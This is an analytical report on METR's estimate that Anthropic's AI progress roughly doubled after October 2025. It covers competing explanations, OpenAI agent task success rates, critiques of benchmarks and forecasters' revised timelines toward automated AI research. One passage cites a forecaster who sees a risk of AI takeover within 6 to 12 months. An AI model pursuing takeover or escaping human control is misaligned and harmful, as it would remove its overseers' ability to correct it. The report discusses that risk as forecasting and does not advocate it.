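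In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, at about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well. The public data alone therefore can't show whether the rate of progress barely changed or nearly tripled.

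The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. The estimate depends heavily on the earlier pace. If Anthropic's true pace before October 2025 was 20 points a year instead of 15, its later pace of 29 points a year is only 1.45 times as fast.

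After also considering evidence it could not publish, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's plainer version, that Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two. The estimate covers only tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, which leaves out much of what researchers do.

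Anthropic had given a lower figure in its public risk report in August, which put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa describes a private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

The difference between "just below two" and "two" matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, which applies if AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the twofold threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically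 accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it.

### A jump or a lasting change of pace

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, scored so far above its predecessors that a single jump could have explained the whole acceleration. METR needed scores from later models to rule this out. The table shows why, using a hypothetical jump of 6 points and the two rates given above. Each figure is how many points the company is ahead of its old trend.

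| Months after October 2025 | One jump in month 6 | Lasting change to the faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 6 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 6 | 14 |

The two cases are a point apart in month 6, which is less than the uncertainty in a model's score, but they are easy to distinguish by month 12.

METR's later points come from unreleased models. To plot them on the same graph as released models, METR dated each one by the day when most Anthropic employees could use it. METR found that the newer internal models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal ones don't.

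AI progress could have both jumped and sped up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fits well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from the new model raises that figure to 1.69.

Any jump here was tiny by AI Impacts' standard of ten years of progress at the old pace. The whole lead after a year is 14 points, which is less than one year of that progress.

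### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI now causes about 80 percent of the acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and its main reasons are redacted.

As an example of how AI helps, one researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third researcher's "favored interpretation" was a factor other than AI, which is redacted in the public version.

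In informal polls in October, employees reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised the small sample and wording of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, research as a whole could speed up much less. Suppose half of a project is programming, which AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half doesn't change. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54 percent, of the time it used to, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. If the other half is a strict bottleneck, no improvement in programming can more than double the output, as noted in a discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher.

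### The possibility of a late gain from reasoning training

nostalgebraist, who noticed that OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's about a year later, proposes that Anthropic's break had little to do with AI helping researchers. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's break, because they were not yet good enough. So perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

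This explanation is simpler than METR's because it attributes two similar events to one cause. It would also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since some of them had already sped up. It fits Kaplan's report that reinforcement learning greatly raised Anthropic's ECI scores.

METR partly agrees, since it also thinks that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about what was keeping the pace high a year later. METR's evidence on that point is mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it rules out a late gain from reasoning training. Davidson, whose reading of the report is discussed below, offers a more general reply to people who doubt AI's role. If AI didn't supply much extra labour, the same research effort must have produced more progress than before, unless hiring or computing for experiments also sped up. Getting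 more progress from the same effort would also make a feedback loop stronger. But if the extra progress came from a new training method, it may end once companies have exploited that method.

Future scores should help decide between the two explanations. If a late gain from reasoning training is the cause, Anthropic's pace should stay at about 29 points a year or slow as the gain runs out, whereas help from AI should increase the pace further as the models improve. There is faint evidence of help from AI, since Mowshowitz notes that the recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. But both figures are well within the range of error, and dprkay, who suspects that the pace reached 2 only recently, warns that the whole pattern might be noise.

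### Research tasks that AI agents still fail

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about what its agents can do. In October 2026, people gave the agents research tasks from their daily work, and the agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of those that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The figure was 23 percent in March.

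Success rates on individual tasks vary widely around the average. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports a success rate of 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring a run is a fairly narrow job, while serving code has to work with a great deal of other software, and small mistakes can make it slow or unreliable. The report's subtitle, "The jagged frontier", refers to this unevenness.

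In an earlier post, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that fails more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks can meet that definition only if occasional success is enough. OpenAI expected the pace of overall progress to increase less than the number of experiments or the amount of code, because research has many other bottlenecks.

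### Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that figures like these discredit the best-known forecasts. He compares two kinds of time horizon at an 80 percent success rate. He estimates one from models' ECI scores, using the past relationship between ECI and METR's time horizons. The other comes from real work inside OpenAI and Google. The ECI-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

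The actual lengths follow from his other ratios. He puts the benchmark-based horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Multiplying them by 33 and 41 respectively gives a little over six hours for both.

The six-hour figure is extrapolated, not measured. In METR's own tests, the 80 percent horizon had reached three hours by April, which is 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it could hardly measure an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours.

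METR and OpenAI may also count human time differently. In its original 2025 paper on time horizons, METR reported that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a software project as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their own code, a task that METR would count as several hours of work might count as less than an hour at OpenAI. That difference alone could explain a large part of the gap.

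Some real tasks may be impossible, an objection that Naam himself discusses. People completed many of METR's tasks before any model tried them, but a researcher can easily hand an agent an experiment that cannot work. Such tasks have a large effect on an 80 percent horizon. Take OpenAI's two figures, 80 percent success at 12 minutes and 46 percent at about 2.8 hours, the middle of the two-to-four-hour range on a logarithmic scale. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible, the agents must succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall:

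0.80 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.94

At 2.8 hours they succeed at 54 percent of the others. METR's formula, fitted to those two points, gives an 80 percent horizon of about 49 minutes on the tasks that can be done, which lowers Naam's ratio from 33 to 8. The 15 percent is only an assumption, but it shows that his result depends heavily on the share of tasks that can't be done, which neither company has to count when it builds a benchmark.

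Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. But from March to October, the horizon seems to have kept up with the trend. By the same formula, the rise from 23 to 46 percent over those seven months implies a horizon three to six times as long, depending on whether one allows for impossible tasks. The recent benchmark trend, a doubling every 3.5 months, gives fourfold growth over the same period. This calculation assumes that researchers gave the agents similar work throughout. If the work got harder as the models improved, the real gain was larger.

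Naam is right that nobody should expect a model with a six-hour benchmark horizon to do six-hour jobs reliably. But a constant gap between tests and real work would not slow the trend. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, even a 33-fold gap would delay the same performance on real work by about a year and a half. He makes a stronger point when he criticises Anthropic for withholding the kind of data that OpenAI has released.

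### How forecasters revised their dates

METR's assessment persuaded several forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner. Five days after it appeared, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Taking 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a similar number (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

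Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. The speed-up is also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although progress on most other measures had been slower than in the scenario. The forecasters now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point where a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI.

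Their extrapolation of how good AI is at choosing research directions gives the summer or early autumn of 2027. Extending the speed-ups that employees report gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when required to match the 1.7-fold speed-up, but a later date when also required to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. These results are not fully independent, because most depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. If the true acceleration is 1.3, many of them are wrong together.

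Cotra's rough guess is that doubling the pace of AI progress would take ten times as much labour. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Model progress depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, and she estimates two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She raises her guess to ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

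Cotra's guess is close to the 12 that Anthropic's employees reported, but that only weakly confirms it. The squaring step assumes that labour and computing have equal weight. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour has to rise about 6-fold with equal weights, less than 4-fold if labour has 70 percent of the weight, and 21-fold if it has 30 percent. Cotra acknowledges that the figure could plausibly be well above or below ten. She thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

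Other well-known forecasters have also changed their views. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Christiano, who had long argued for gradual progress, among those who now expect very rapid progress soon. He sees a risk that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. He can hold this view without believing in jumps, since smooth progress can also be very fast. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and thinks some people are overreacting.

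### Earlier automation and an accelerating loop

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, and as moderate evidence for the separate forecast that progress will then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration requires a feedback loop strong enough to speed up even with a fixed stock of computing, meaning a returns parameter above 1.

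He divides the loop into three stages. In the first, better models supply more research labour. That stage now looks much stronger than he had thought, because research labour seems to have risen a lot while the models improved only about as much as they used to in two years.

In the second stage, extra labour has to increase total research effort, even though experiments also need computing power. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless. But computing power could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only in larger models, in which case progress would slow if the hardware stopped growing. Hardware kept growing during the period METR studied, so the assessment can't show what would happen in a loop on fixed hardware.

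The third stage turns research effort into better models. Davidson thinks this stage is a little stronger than he had believed, because part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier. He concludes that the evidence favours an accelerating loop but "could still go either way". METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, which he counts as slight support. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

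### The first-step fallacy and today's forecasts

AI is helping most with programming and other work that is easy to specify. METR reports that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" there. These are first steps, and forecasts that treat them as evidence that full automation is a year away could be repeating the mistake that Bar-Hillel criticised translation researchers for in 1960.

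Simple arithmetic shows how far the first doubling may be from the goal. If AI does a share a of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes

1 ÷ (1 − a)

times as fast. Doing half of the work doubles the speed. A tenfold speed-up requires 90 percent, and a hundredfold speed-up 99 percent. As with driverless cars, the remaining work may be the hardest to automate, and the doubling doesn't show how hard it is.

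But today's forecasters have better evidence than Simon and Newell did. The 1954 translation system worked on sentences its designers had chosen. METR's estimate of a doubling, by contrast, concerns the finished models, so it already includes the time researchers lose to meetings, failed experiments and waiting for computers. If only programming had become faster and everything else were a strict bottleneck, the models would not have improved much sooner.

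Recent forecasts of this speed-up have also mostly been too low. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted that research speed would double around 2028. These errors are a reason to take the new estimates seriously, but forecasters could still overcorrect, especially when so many have revised their dates because of the same document.

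The tasks agents still fail are another reason for caution. OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing. The company's success rates cover only the work researchers hand over to agents, so they leave out the decision about what to work on.
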